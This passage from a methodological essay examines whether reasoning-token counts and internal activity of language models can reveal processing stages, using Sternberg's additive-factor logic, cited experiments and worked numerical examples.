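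The experimenter should therefore fix one high threshold in advance instead of averaging over all of them. Even then, an early-exit network's prediction for a particular image can get worse at later exits, as Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*. They propose a modification, applied after training, that encourages the network to become gradually more confident. This might make the exit a better sign of when processing is complete, but the experimenter would have to report that they tested the modified network.

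Sixty-two scenes are far too few for effects as weak as the effect of meaning. With the same variability as before, an equivalence test would need about 1,700 scenes to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out interactions more than half as large as that effect, even if the true interaction were zero. If the factors had effects four times as large, and the test's bounds grew in proportion, about 110 scenes would be enough, so finding stronger factors would take much less work than collecting more photographs.

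MSDNet is also a poor choice, because it has only five exits and its connections let early results skip later layers. Several trained copies of a recurrent classifier would be better, since a delayed process can continue at the next update.

Finally, the experiment should include two factors that probably affect the same process, such as noise and blur. If the effects of noise and viewpoint add while those of noise and blur interact, the additive result is more convincing, because the same network and stopping rule can evidently produce an interaction. If the effects of every pair of factors add, the experimenter should suspect that the measure produces additivity whatever the network does.

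## Counting the reasoning tokens of language models

Reasoning tokens are a much finer measure than MSDNet's five exits, and a delayed step can continue with the next token. Several studies have compared token counts with human response times, and one has tested whether the counts for two problems are additive. That test measures something different from Sternberg's, though the two sound similar.

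### Agreement with human response times

In 2025 de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same set of problems, which covered seven types. The McGovern Institute reports that the problems that took people longest also took the models the most tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. Puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid took the most time and the most tokens.

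Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report the correlations for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The correlations averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type, and the correlation between the averages for the seven types was 0.97. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only seven points, and almost any measure of difficulty would separate simple sums from grid puzzles.

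*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested a task where a problem's form gives little clue to its difficulty. People read two observations and chose the hypothesis that better explained them. In one item, the observations are that Alec works at a renaissance fair and that something then has to look like part of the act. The hypotheses are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is correct. Each of 120 people did 40 of the 160 items.

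Longer items took people longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing response times with token counts. The remaining correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that Arthur told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, which was not significantly below DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. Some of the agreement may therefore have little to do with training a model to reason.

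The relationship also holds for questions with no correct answer. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When the two posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31 percent longer than on other pairs, and the models used from 51 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306 percent (Qwen 3.5 9B) more tokens.

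For single decisions, the correlation between people's times and the models' tokens was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged all the pairs with the same combination of slurs. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual people's times, but random groups of the same size did not produce the same rise.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words faster when the pairings match common associations. For example, Lee and Lai told a model always to put men under "career" and women under "family", or the reverse, and then asked it to sort a name such as Steve. The ten tests covered topics from flowers and insects to race. On average, o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens for pairings that went against common associations. The difference was significant in nine tests,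 with effect sizes of 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects, of 0.12 to 0.72, in eight tests.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, used more tokens for the stereotyped pairings in all six tests about race or gender. It also refused 21 percent of all requests and often mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name in its reasoning. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis because they tended to be much longer than answers. An experimenter who included them could mistake the tokens used to decline a request for tokens needed to process it.

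### Correlation and additivity

These results make token counts a plausible duration measure, but a high correlation says almost nothing about additivity. Here are invented results for four versions of a problem:

| | Neither factor | First factor | Second factor | Both factors | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 0 s |
| Model | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens | 600 tokens | 100 tokens |

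The correlation between the two rows is 0.98, or 0.99 after taking logarithms. But the factors add for people and multiply for the model, so an experimenter would infer separate stages only for people. Most of these studies also analysed logarithms, which is reasonable for comparing seconds with tokens but would hide such an interaction.

Two of the experiments crossed factors. In Davidson's, the posts varied independently in their slurs, topic, swearing, replies and number of likes, and in the apparent race and gender of the author. These data could show whether a shared slur adds the same number of tokens when the posts also share a topic as when they don't. Davidson's benchmark for human times includes each attribute's separate effect but no interactions.

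Lee and Lai's effect is itself an interaction. Crossing the name (a man's or a woman's) with the category that the instructions assign to it (career or family) gives a two-by-two design, and the interaction is the extra reasoning tokens that the model uses for unexpected pairings. By Sternberg's reasoning, the name and the category affect at least one stage in common. This is unsurprising, since the model has to match one with the other.

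In a more useful case, from arithmetic, Hu and Wang compared sums that require carrying with sums that don't, in digits and in words. Carrying slowed people significantly for digits (t = 2.80) but not for words (t = 1.13), and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts followed the same pattern. Hu and Wang treat this as a difference between the formats, but if the two effects in people were independent and had equal standard errors, the difference between them would be only 1.2 times its standard error. The direct test would be to calculate how much the effect of carrying on token counts differs between digits and words, much as Dehaene did with response times for the effect of distance in different notations.

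### Effort settings and failed attempts

Some models have a setting for reasoning effort. Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six types of problem. Within each type, the correlation between token counts and human response times was nearly the same at every setting. The Bayes factors favoured no change by only about 2.4 to one, which is inconclusive.

A bigger difficulty is that the effort setting barely changed the number of reasoning tokens. In arithmetic, the averages at high and low effort were almost equal. Hu and Wang had warned that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't change the length of the reasoning, and in arithmetic, at least, it didn't. They conclude that the setting caps the number of tokens, while training determines how a model divides them among problems. If so, an experimenter can't vary the effort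 setting in place of a stopping threshold to check that effects add at several thresholds.

People and models also differ in how long they spend on problems they get wrong. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed data from de Varda's study and the experiments behind it. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27 percent longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failures were about 26 percent longer than their successes. The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning about short stories. It was less clear for relational reasoning. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successes were longer for both, although each model made only five to eight errors.

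Each model attempted each puzzle once, so Wang compared models that solved a puzzle with models that failed it. The data can't show whether a given model writes more when it fails than when it succeeds.

If wrong answers differ in length from correct ones, including or excluding them could decide the result of an additive-factor experiment. Suppose that correct answers take 200 tokens with neither factor, 300 with either one and 400 with both, so the interaction contrast is zero. Suppose also that with both factors, 30 percent of answers are wrong and take 600 tokens. Including them raises that cell's mean to 460 and creates an interaction of 60 tokens. If failures were shorter than successes, as they were for people on the grid puzzles, including them would push the contrast below zero. Making the problems easy enough for errors to be rare avoids having to choose whether to include them.

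### The compute law

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, come closest to testing additivity in token counts. They define a model's reasoning compute on a question x as

C(x) = E[ℓ(r)]

where r is the reasoning that the model writes, ℓ(r) is its length in tokens, and E is the average over repeated attempts. They define the complexity κ(x) as the number of steps in the shortest correct solution on an idealised computer. Their compute law is a hypothesis about an ideal model, whose reasoning compute would be proportional to complexity apart from a remainder that becomes negligible for complex questions.

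Finding the shortest solution is generally infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues test two properties that together imply the law under certain conditions. The first is that more complex questions never take fewer tokens. They wrote 40 template questions, each with 30 versions that apply the same operation between one and 30 times. For ten of the 11 models, the rank correlation between the number of operations and the average token count was at least 0.967. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it was 0.875. This is strong evidence that longer calculations take more tokens, but the test varies only the number of operations.

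The second property is that two independent questions asked together should take as many tokens as the two take in total when asked separately. Zhang and colleagues count questions as independent if they involve different mathematical concepts. They sorted the 500 problems of MATH500, a standard collection, into 250 pairs, each with problems from two different subjects, such as algebra and geometry. Each model answered each problem alone and then both problems of a pair in one prompt, which began "Answer the following questions in order". Each model answered every prompt eight times.

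Their measure is the normalised mean absolute deviation:

nMAD = mean of |C(both) − C(first) − C(second)| ÷ mean of [C(first) + C(second)]

A model whose token counts added perfectly would score zero. None came close:

| Model | nMAD of token counts |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.322 |
| AdaptThink-7B | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.337 |
| Thinkless-1.5B | 0.339 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.343 |
| Nemotron-14B | 0.354 |
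| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.368 |
| Sky-T1-32B | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-80B-Next | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.528 |

Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither did AdaptThink and Thinkless, two models trained to control the length of their reasoning. The figure for Gemini is less reliable because Google's interface returns only a summary of the reasoning. Most pairs took fewer tokens than the sum of their parts. Rewording the prompts made little difference, and three models that also answered pairs of common-sense questions scored between 0.475 and 0.481.

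Zhang and colleagues open with an example from the full DeepSeek-R1, which used 1,197 tokens on a squaring question but only 817 on one that asked it to work out a sum and then square the result. It answered the squaring question correctly 38 percent of the time and the combined question 50 percent of the time. In this example, unlike in the 250 pairs, one calculation feeds into the other. Adding a step can therefore go with shorter reasoning, which is hard to explain if the model does the same squaring in both cases.

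Zhang and colleagues then trained four of the models to be more additive. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, wrote eight answers to each problem and each pair of problems in a new collection. For each pair, they picked three correct answers, one to each problem and one to the pair, so that the first two lengths added up as closely as possible to the third. Training on about 3,900 such examples reduced DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's nMAD from 0.528 to 0.314 and DeepSeek-R1-8B's from 0.423 to 0.328.

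Average accuracy across six sets of problems also improved for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, from 47.6 to 52.4 percent, compared with 49.3 percent after training on correct answers picked at random. All four models scored higher when the answers were selected by length than when they were picked at random. But selecting by length may have changed other things, such as how thoroughly the chosen answers dealt with both problems in a pair.

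### A fixed overhead and the missing fourth cell

Zhang and colleagues compare three prompts, whereas an interaction contrast needs four. Suppose that every answer carries an overhead of h tokens, for example for an opening remark and a final check, however many problems the prompt contains. If the problems themselves take s₁ and s₂ tokens, then

C(first) = h + s₁

C(second) = h + s₂

C(both) = h + s₁ + s₂

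The pair falls short of the sum of its parts by (h + s₁) + (h + s₂) − (h + s₁ + s₂) = h, because the two separate answers include the overhead twice and the joint answer includes it once. Now add a fourth prompt with neither problem, which would take h tokens. The interaction contrast is

(h + s₁ + s₂) − (h + s₁) − (h + s₂) + h = 0

The test of the compute law is an interaction contrast in which the fourth cell, the basic task with neither operation added, is set to zero. Taylor's 1966 test of pure insertion included the basic task, so it did not need to assume a value for that cell.

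A prompt with no problem in it would be an odd thing to give a model. The experimenter can instead put two problems in every prompt and vary how hard each one is. Suppose that the overhead is 600 tokens, the first problem takes 400 tokens in an easy version and 900 in a hard one, and the second takes 500 or 1,300:

| | First problem easy | First problem hard |
|---|---|---|
| Second problem easy | 1,500 | 2,000 |
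| Second problem hard | 2,300 | 2,800 |

The contrast is 2,800 − 2,000 − 2,300 + 1,500 = 0, so the effects are exactly additive. But the nMAD is 600/2,750 = 0.22, because each pair takes 600 tokens fewer than its two problems would take separately, and the separate totals average 2,750 tokens.

A proportional saving has the same effect. If a model always used 70 percent as many reasoning tokens to answer two problems together as to answer them separately, its nMAD would be 0.30 and the contrast would still be zero.

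Random variation also raises the score, because positive and negative deviations don't cancel when their absolute values are used. Suppose each problem takes 2,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 between attempts, and pairs are perfectly additive. With eight attempts at each prompt, the expected nMAD is about 0.14.

The overhead alone can't explain the results, however. To produce DeepSeek-R1-7B's score of 0.337, it would have to make up two-thirds of an average answer to a single problem, but Zhang and colleagues describe introductory and linking text as a very small part of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 0.528, and overhead can't produce a score above 0.5 because the overhead in two separate answers can't exceed their total length.

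In one of that model's pairs, the first problem was to count the possible assortments of six cookies of three kinds, and the second was to find the remainder of a polynomial division. Given separately, the problems took an average of 2,177 and 3,547 tokens, and the model was always right. Given together, they took 732 tokens, fewer than either alone, and the model got both right only a quarter of the time. Its reasoning on the pair reads like a short textbook solution, with an arithmetic error and no checking. The model seems to have switched to a different way of answering, so the comparison doesn't meet Sternberg's requirement that the same operations occur at every level.

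### A factorial test for stages

The two-by-two design with easy and hard problems would make a good first experiment because there is already strong reason to expect two stages. A model told to answer in order should work on one problem and then the other. If the method failed here, we shouldn't trust it on harder cases.

The effects in the invented table are 500 and 800 tokens. If they multiplied instead of adding, the last cell would hold 2,000 × 2,300/1,500 = 3,067 tokens and the contrast would be 267, so an equivalence test with bounds of −250 and 250 would just exclude multiplication. Suppose the true contrast has a standard deviation of 600 tokens across sets of problems, and attempts at the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1,000. With eight attempts per prompt, about 120 sets would give an 80 percent chance of establishing approximate additivity if the true average contrast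 is zero. At four prompts per set, that is 3,840 answers, which would cost little compared with testing people.

All four prompts in a set should have the same layout and number of tokens, and the limit on answer length must be high enough that the hardest pairs rarely reach it. Half the sets should have the two subjects in the opposite order. If the reasoning is visible, the experimenter can also count the tokens for each problem separately and check whether making the first problem harder changes the count for the second.

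The method is more interesting when applied to a single problem whose stages are unknown. One could ask a model to apply a rule five or nine times, as in Zhang and colleagues' templates, and present the parts of the rule either in a sensible order or scrambled. Neither change alters the length of the prompt. If the model first works out the rule and then applies it, scrambling might add 60 tokens regardless of the number of applications. If it returns to the scrambled text for each application and uses an extra 15 tokens each time, scrambling adds 75 tokens for five applications and 135 for nine, a contrast of 60 tokens.

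A third factor, the size of the numbers in the rule, should interact with the number of times the rule is applied, because larger numbers make each application longer. Finding that interaction would show that the experiment can detect interactions. Because the model writes its tokens one after another, additive effects on its token count would be better evidence of successive stages than additive effects on the total count from a system that follows several lines of reasoning at once.

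### Whether unrelated problems stay independent

Two problems can be mathematically unrelated without being independent for the model that solves them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, used the same 250 pairs and varied what a model saw before attempting the second problem. They counted the second problem as solved if any of several attempts gave the right answer. These are the averages for four DeepSeek models:

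| Shown before the second problem | Second problem solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the first problem | 36.2% |
| The answer to the first problem | 57.2% |
| The reasoning and answer | 58.3% |

Success at dividing polynomials was 21 percentage points higher when the prompt included the answer to the first problem, a question about cookies, though that answer doesn't help with the division. The prompts also gave different instructions, and Liu and colleagues say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the first answer. They had no estimate of the uncertainty in these differences. The effect of the first answer would be easy to test by keeping the instructions the same and inserting the answer to some other problem.

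If material from the first problem affects the second, selective influence is in doubt. Suppose that long reasoning on a hard first problem makes the model write 10 percent more on the next one. In the earlier example, the second problem would then take 550 tokens instead of 500 when easy, and 1,430 instead of 1,300 when hard. The contrast would be 130 − 50 = 80 tokens, even though the model still finishes one problem before starting the other.

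Accuracy on the pairs raises a similar worry. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-7B answered both problems correctly in only 2.4 percent of single attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same model solved 86.8 percent of MATH500 problems given one at a time, which would give about 75 percent for pairs if success on one problem were independent of success on the other. Part of this gap may come from how a program extracted two answers from one response. But if the model really fails nearly every pair, its token counts for pairs and for single problems come from very different behaviour.

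### Padding, repetition and trained habits

Some reasoning tokens are padding that doesn't advance the solution. Zhang and colleagues removed hesitations such as "Hmm", empty filler and duplicate sentences from the reasoning of two models. Between 86 and 93 percent of the text remained, and its length correlated with the original length at 0.87 to 0.93. They conclude that padding only rescales the counts. That would be true if padding were the same share of every answer, but with a correlation of about 0.9, the share could still vary between cells. Suppose the four cells contain 100, 150, 180 and 230 useful tokens, so that the effects of the two factors are additive. If padding adds 10 percent in the first three cells and 20 percent in the hardest, the totals are 110, 165, 198 and 276, and the interaction contrast is 23 instead of 0.

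Repetition is harder to filter out because some of it is real checking. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 usually defines the problem, breaks it down to reach a first solution, and then reconsiders the problem several times. Many later rounds return to formulations it has already tried. Accuracy on each problem was highest within a certain range of reasoning lengths and substantially lower above that range. The model also wrote long, looping reasoning about some simple control sentences.

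Additive effects can turn into an interaction when a model goes over the whole problem again. Suppose that a model restates a problem in 50 tokens, or 90 if the wording is garbled, and solves it in 150 tokens, or 250 if the calculation is hard. The totals are 200, 240, 300 and 340. If a hard calculation also makes the model go through everything twice, the two totals for hard calculations become 600 and 680, and the contrast rises from 0 to 40 tokens. Restating and solving are still separate processes, but the difficulty of the calculation now determines how often both run.

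A model may also switch between short and long reasoning. In Davidson's study, the token counts of five of the six models departed significantly from a single-peaked distribution, while people's adjusted times did not. Davidson notes that a mixture of easy and hard pairs could produce this departure without two kinds of process. Suppose a model has a short mode of 100 tokens and a long mode of 500. One factor raises the chance of the long mode from 20 to 60 percent, and another lengthens the long mode to 700 tokens. The mean is 180 tokens with neither factor, 340 with the first, 220 with the second and 460 with both, which gives a contrast of 80. Plotting the distribution in each cell would show whether a factor lengthens the reasoning or only makes long reasoning more common.

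The way a model picks its tokens also affects the count. Arthur first ran the models with the most probable token always chosen, which gives a repeatable count but sometimes sends a model into a loop. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation across items was 2,801 tokens. It fell to 224 when Arthur sampled tokens at random and averaged 25 runs of each item, and the correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Taking logarithms reduces the effect of loops, but an additive-factor experiment needs the raw counts. If single runs made the interaction contrasts noisier in the same proportion, an experimenter would need more than 150 times as many problems to match the precision of the averaged runs.

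Rounding is a smaller problem. Every count that Lee and Lai received for o3-mini was a multiple of 64. True counts of 60, 63, 63 and 66 are additive, but rounding them up gives 64, 64, 64 and 128, which have a contrast of 64. Fixed exits cause the same distortion, and averaging over problems whose lengths vary widely reduces it.

The most serious objection to inferring processing from token counts is that a model may have learned how long its reasoning should be. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues argued in 2026 that token counts may reflect wordy habits, since GPT-OSS-120B writes at length even about 2 + 2. Davidson's results count against the simplest version of this objection, because the posts were similar in length and had no correct answers to memorise. But Davidson accepts that models may have learned to write more whenever two options are hard to separate.

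Training changes the relationship between tokens and difficulty. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained to imitate another model's reasoning still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Most of the 11 models in Zhang and colleagues' table learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1, or were built on models that had learned this way, so their failure to add may not tell us much about models trained in other ways.

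Zhang and colleagues' training made token counts more additive by using examples chosen because their lengths added up. It did not reward any particular way of organising the model's work. A model could learn from such examples to write about as much for a pair as for its two parts together, so additive counts may not be evidence of separate stages. An experimenter who finds additivity should therefore ask whether the model's developers trained it on the length of its reasoning, which outsiders don't know for most commercial models.

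## Checking inferred stages against a network's internals

Anyone with a full copy of a network can check a conclusion about its stages by recording every number it computes, then running the same input again and changing some of those numbers partway through. Psychologists can do this only very roughly with people, but their work with brain recordings shows what such a check has to establish.

### Separate modifiability

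Sternberg counts two processes, A and B, as distinct if an experimenter can change each one without changing the other, a property he calls separate modifiability. The evidence comes from two factors, F and G, where F influences only A and G influences only B.

A process-specific measure reflects changes in one process only (Sternberg's word is "pure"). With one such measure for each process, the experimenter needs four results:

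- F changes the measure of A.
- F does not change the measure of B.
- G changes the measure of B.
- G does not change the measure of A.

With only the first two results, the measure of B might be too insensitive to register any change. The third result rules that out. Without the fourth, there would be no evidence that B can change while A stays the same.

A composite measure reflects both processes, so the experimenter also needs a combination rule, which specifies how their contributions combine. In the additive-factor method, the composite measure is total response time, and the combination rule is that stage durations add up.

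Smulders and colleagues used both kinds of measure in a 1995 experiment that Sternberg describes. A digit told each of 14 people which hand to respond with. The digit was easier or harder to see, and the response was either one keystroke or three. Before a hand moves, the part of the brain that controls it becomes more active than the part that controls the other hand, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the difference. The start of this difference divides the response time into two intervals. These are the effects of each factor in milliseconds, with standard errors:

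| | Until the difference appears | From then until the response | Whole response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit harder to see | 34 ± 6 | 1 ± 8 | 34 ± 3 |
| Three keystrokes | 4 ± 8 | 21 ± 7 | 25 ± 7 |

The effects on total response time were additive (interaction 2 ± 5 ms), and nearly all of each effect fell within one interval. The recordings also show which process came first, which the response times alone could not.

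The near-zero effects are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of extra keystrokes on the first interval runs from about −13 to 21 ms, so the true effect could be as large as the one on the second interval. Sternberg thinks the order of the conditions probably inflated the standard errors.

Separately modifiable processes don't have to be successive. In a 1992 experiment by Osman and colleagues, six people used the position of a character to choose which hand to respond with, and its category (letter or digit) to decide whether to respond at all. A less natural rule for choosing the hand delayed that choice by 121 ms and the decision whether to respond by 3 ms. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart delayed the decision whether to respond by 43 ms and the choice of hand by less than 3 ms. The two processes passed Sternberg's test for separate modifiability,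 yet other features of the recordings indicated that they ran in parallel.

### Process-specific measures in a network

If a larger experiment on the hypothetical recurrent network that compares two numbers gave exactly additive means of 12, 17, 20 and 25 settling cycles, the experimenter would infer that the network converts the numbers into quantities and then compares them.

To measure the conversion separately, the experimenter can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity. Here the probe tries to read both quantities after every update. Conversion ends at the first update from which the probe stays correct, and the remaining cycles belong to the comparison. If the inference is right, the results should look like this:

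| | Conversion | Comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, far apart | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Digits, close together | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Words, far apart | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Words, close together | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Notation adds 8 cycles to the conversion and none to the comparison. Closeness adds 5 cycles to the comparison and none to the conversion. These are the four results Sternberg requires.

The experimenter might also look for units that respond to only one factor, but units chosen for being selective will tend to look selective. In the 2001 brain-imaging study of number comparison, notation changed activity in nine regions by an average of 0.17 percent, and closeness changed it by 0.06 percent. In seven other regions, closeness changed activity by 0.32 percent and notation by 0.04 percent. These figures may overstate the separation. Sternberg points out that the regions sensitive to closeness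 seem to have qualified only if notation did not alter that sensitivity. In his own analysis, three of the nine notation regions also showed a significant effect of closeness or an interaction with it. The experimenter should therefore choose units with one set of inputs and test them with another.

A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. Sternberg makes the same point about brain recordings, which may pick up activity that accompanies a task without being necessary for it. Studies of brain damage and magnetic stimulation avoid this problem because they measure how performance changes when the brain is altered. Experimenters can alter a network much more precisely than a brain.

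### Replacing activity and holding it back

Deleting the units that hold the quantities would be a poor test. The comparison would have nothing to work on, so the network would fail whether or not it had stages. It is more informative to copy activity from one run into another. The stage account predicts these effects, in cycles:

| Intervention | Effect of notation | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|
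| None | 8 | 5 |
| After update 7, give the word version the finished quantities from the digit version | 0 | 5 |
| When conversion ends, give the close pair the quantities from the far pair | 8 | 0 |
| Change unrelated activity by the same amount | 8 | 5 |

In the second row, the comparison can start after 7 cycles, before the network has finished converting the words. The experimenter should copy only the activity that carries the quantities and hold it fixed so that the unfinished conversion can't overwrite it. If the network reads its input only at the start, copying the entire state would reveal nothing about the network's organisation, because the word run would become identical to the digit run and finish at the same time regardless.

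The third row tests whether closeness acts only after the conversion. If closeness had also slowed the conversion, part of its effect would remain. The matched pairs have the larger number in the same position, so the correct answer doesn't change.

These interventions can also reveal an overlap between stages that response times don't show. Suppose the comparison starts working on partial quantities four cycles before the conversion ends, and takes 9 cycles for far pairs or 14 for close ones. The first total is still 7 + 9 − 4 = 12, and the others are still 17, 20 and 25. The probe would give the same results too. But if the word version received finished quantities after update 7, its comparison could not start early. A far pair would then take 7 + 9 = 16 cycles instead of 12, and half the effect of notation would remain.

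A more direct test is to hold the comparison units at their starting values until the conversion has ended. This delays every answer by four cycles in the overlapping network, but changes nothing in a network with true stages, where those units don't start computing until the conversion ends. The same test would detect cascaded processing like that in the simulated reading models.

Holding back the comparison would therefore refute the inferred stages if it delayed the answers. The claim that notation affects only the conversion would be refuted if words remained slower than digits when both versions started the comparison at the same time with the same quantities. In either case, the experimenter must first use the control in the last row to show that the intervention itself doesn't disrupt the network.

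Failing to find the stages is weaker evidence against them. The network may hold the quantities in a form that a simple probe can't read. Disabling a unit may also have no effect because other units perform the same function or later layers compensate for the damage.

### Separating grammar from meaning in a language model

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) comes close to testing separate modifiability in a language model, though it measures information instead of time. The study used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars".

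For each sentence, they averaged the model's activity over other sentences with the same grammatical pattern. The average should keep what the sentences share, their grammar, and lose most of what differs, their meaning. They also averaged the activity for translations of the sentence into six languages, which should keep the meaning and lose most of the grammar. They then removed the part of the sentence's activity X that pointed in the same direction as the average S:

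X − (X·S/|S|²)S

Two tests measured the damage. One was whether a classifier could identify the grammatical pattern, and the other was whether the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences with the most similar activity. These are the results at the best layer for each test:

| Removed from the activity | Pattern identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
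| The grammar average | 10% | 90% |
| The meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| A mismatched grammar average | 81% | 85% |
| A mismatched meaning average | 85% | 83% |

Each removal harmed only the matching test, as separate modifiability requires. But a result for the best layer can hide damage at other layers. Acevedo and colleagues also compared which sentences are nearest neighbours in the model's activity. By this measure, removing the grammar average significantly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, while removing the meaning average left grammatical similarity largely intact. They suggest that removing grammar also removes information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

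Acevedo and colleagues edited recorded activity but did not run the rest of the model on the edited version. Their results therefore show that the model stores grammar and meaning partly separately, but a single process could still use both. Testing for stages would require making the same edits while the model runs and measuring how they change its processing time.

### Layer-by-layer dynamics and human response times

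Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked inside models for signs of the conflict that slows people down. The full study covered 18 language models, with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, and two image classifiers. It used six tasks:

| Task | Example of a tempting wrong answer | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Chicago for Illinois, instead of Springfield | Accuracy, response time, typing |
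| Choosing between two cities | The same | Accuracy, response time |
| Classifying animals | A whale as a fish | Accuracy, response time, mouse movements |
| Completing sentences about gender | "Man" for a carpenter who is a grandmother | None |
| Judging logical arguments | "Invalid" for a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | Accuracy, response time |
| Recognising distorted objects | None | Accuracy, response time |

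For the language models, they converted the activity at each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. Two of their measures compare the correct answer with a tempting wrong one. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays more probable than the wrong one, much like the stable-answer layer discussed earlier. "Change of mind" measures how far the probabilities favoured the wrong answer before shifting away from it. For example, if the log-odds of the correct answer fall to −2 at some layer and end at 3, the change of mind is 2. If they end at −0.5, it is 1.5, because the log-odds have recovered only part of the way to zero.

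Both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting wrong answer, although change of mind did not follow this pattern for gender or logical arguments. When recalling capitals, the medium-sized OLMo-2 13B tended to favor the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one later. The smallest model favored the tempting city throughout, and the largest the correct one.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether these and other layer-by-layer measures could predict the human data better than the model's final probabilities alone. They did in many combinations of model, task and measure, even when compared with the probabilities at a middle layer, but in many others they explained almost none of the variation in the human data. Larger models did not always predict the human data better, and for classifying animals they predicted it worse.

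These results suggest that some inputs are difficult for people and models in similar ways, but they don't test additivity, because the analysis related one measure to another and didn't examine how the effects of two factors combine.

A model can switch from the wrong answer to the correct one, which Hu and colleagues call "two-stage processing", without having stages in Sternberg's sense. Suppose that support for Chicago grows by 2 units per layer until it levels off at 20, while support for Springfield grows by 1 unit per layer for 30 layers. Chicago leads until layer 20 and Springfield leads afterwards, even though both processes start at the first layer and neither depends on the other finishing.

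### The order of processing across layers

In the late 2010s, researchers began using probes to look for an order of processing in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), this work found surface features of words in the lower layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers. The models were small by current standards, but later studies have found a broadly similar order. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026), surface features mattered most in the early layers of two newer models, and structural properties mattered more in the middle and late layers.

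*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes previous findings that grammatical errors typically make a sentence surprising at earlier layers of a model than errors of meaning do. An experimenter could vary the two kinds of error independently and test whether each changes only the layers associated with it. The paper also cites evidence that models revise low-level decisions using higher-level information, so processing doesn't simply run from words to grammar to meaning.

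Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, intervened on whole layers. They deleted single layers from language models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model. Damage to the first layer was catastrophic. Elsewhere the models were remarkably robust, and overall the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy. Based on these and other results, they proposed four stages:

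1. The model combines nearby tokens into words and names.
2. It builds up features of the text.
3. It turns those features into predictions of the next token.
4. It sharpens the final prediction.

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once. Their layer-swapping results support this. If one stage ended and the next began between two middle layers, swapping those layers should do noticeable harm, but swaps in the middle did little harm. Later summaries can make the boundaries sound firmer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, cites this work for the claim that layers' behaviour changes sharply with depth.

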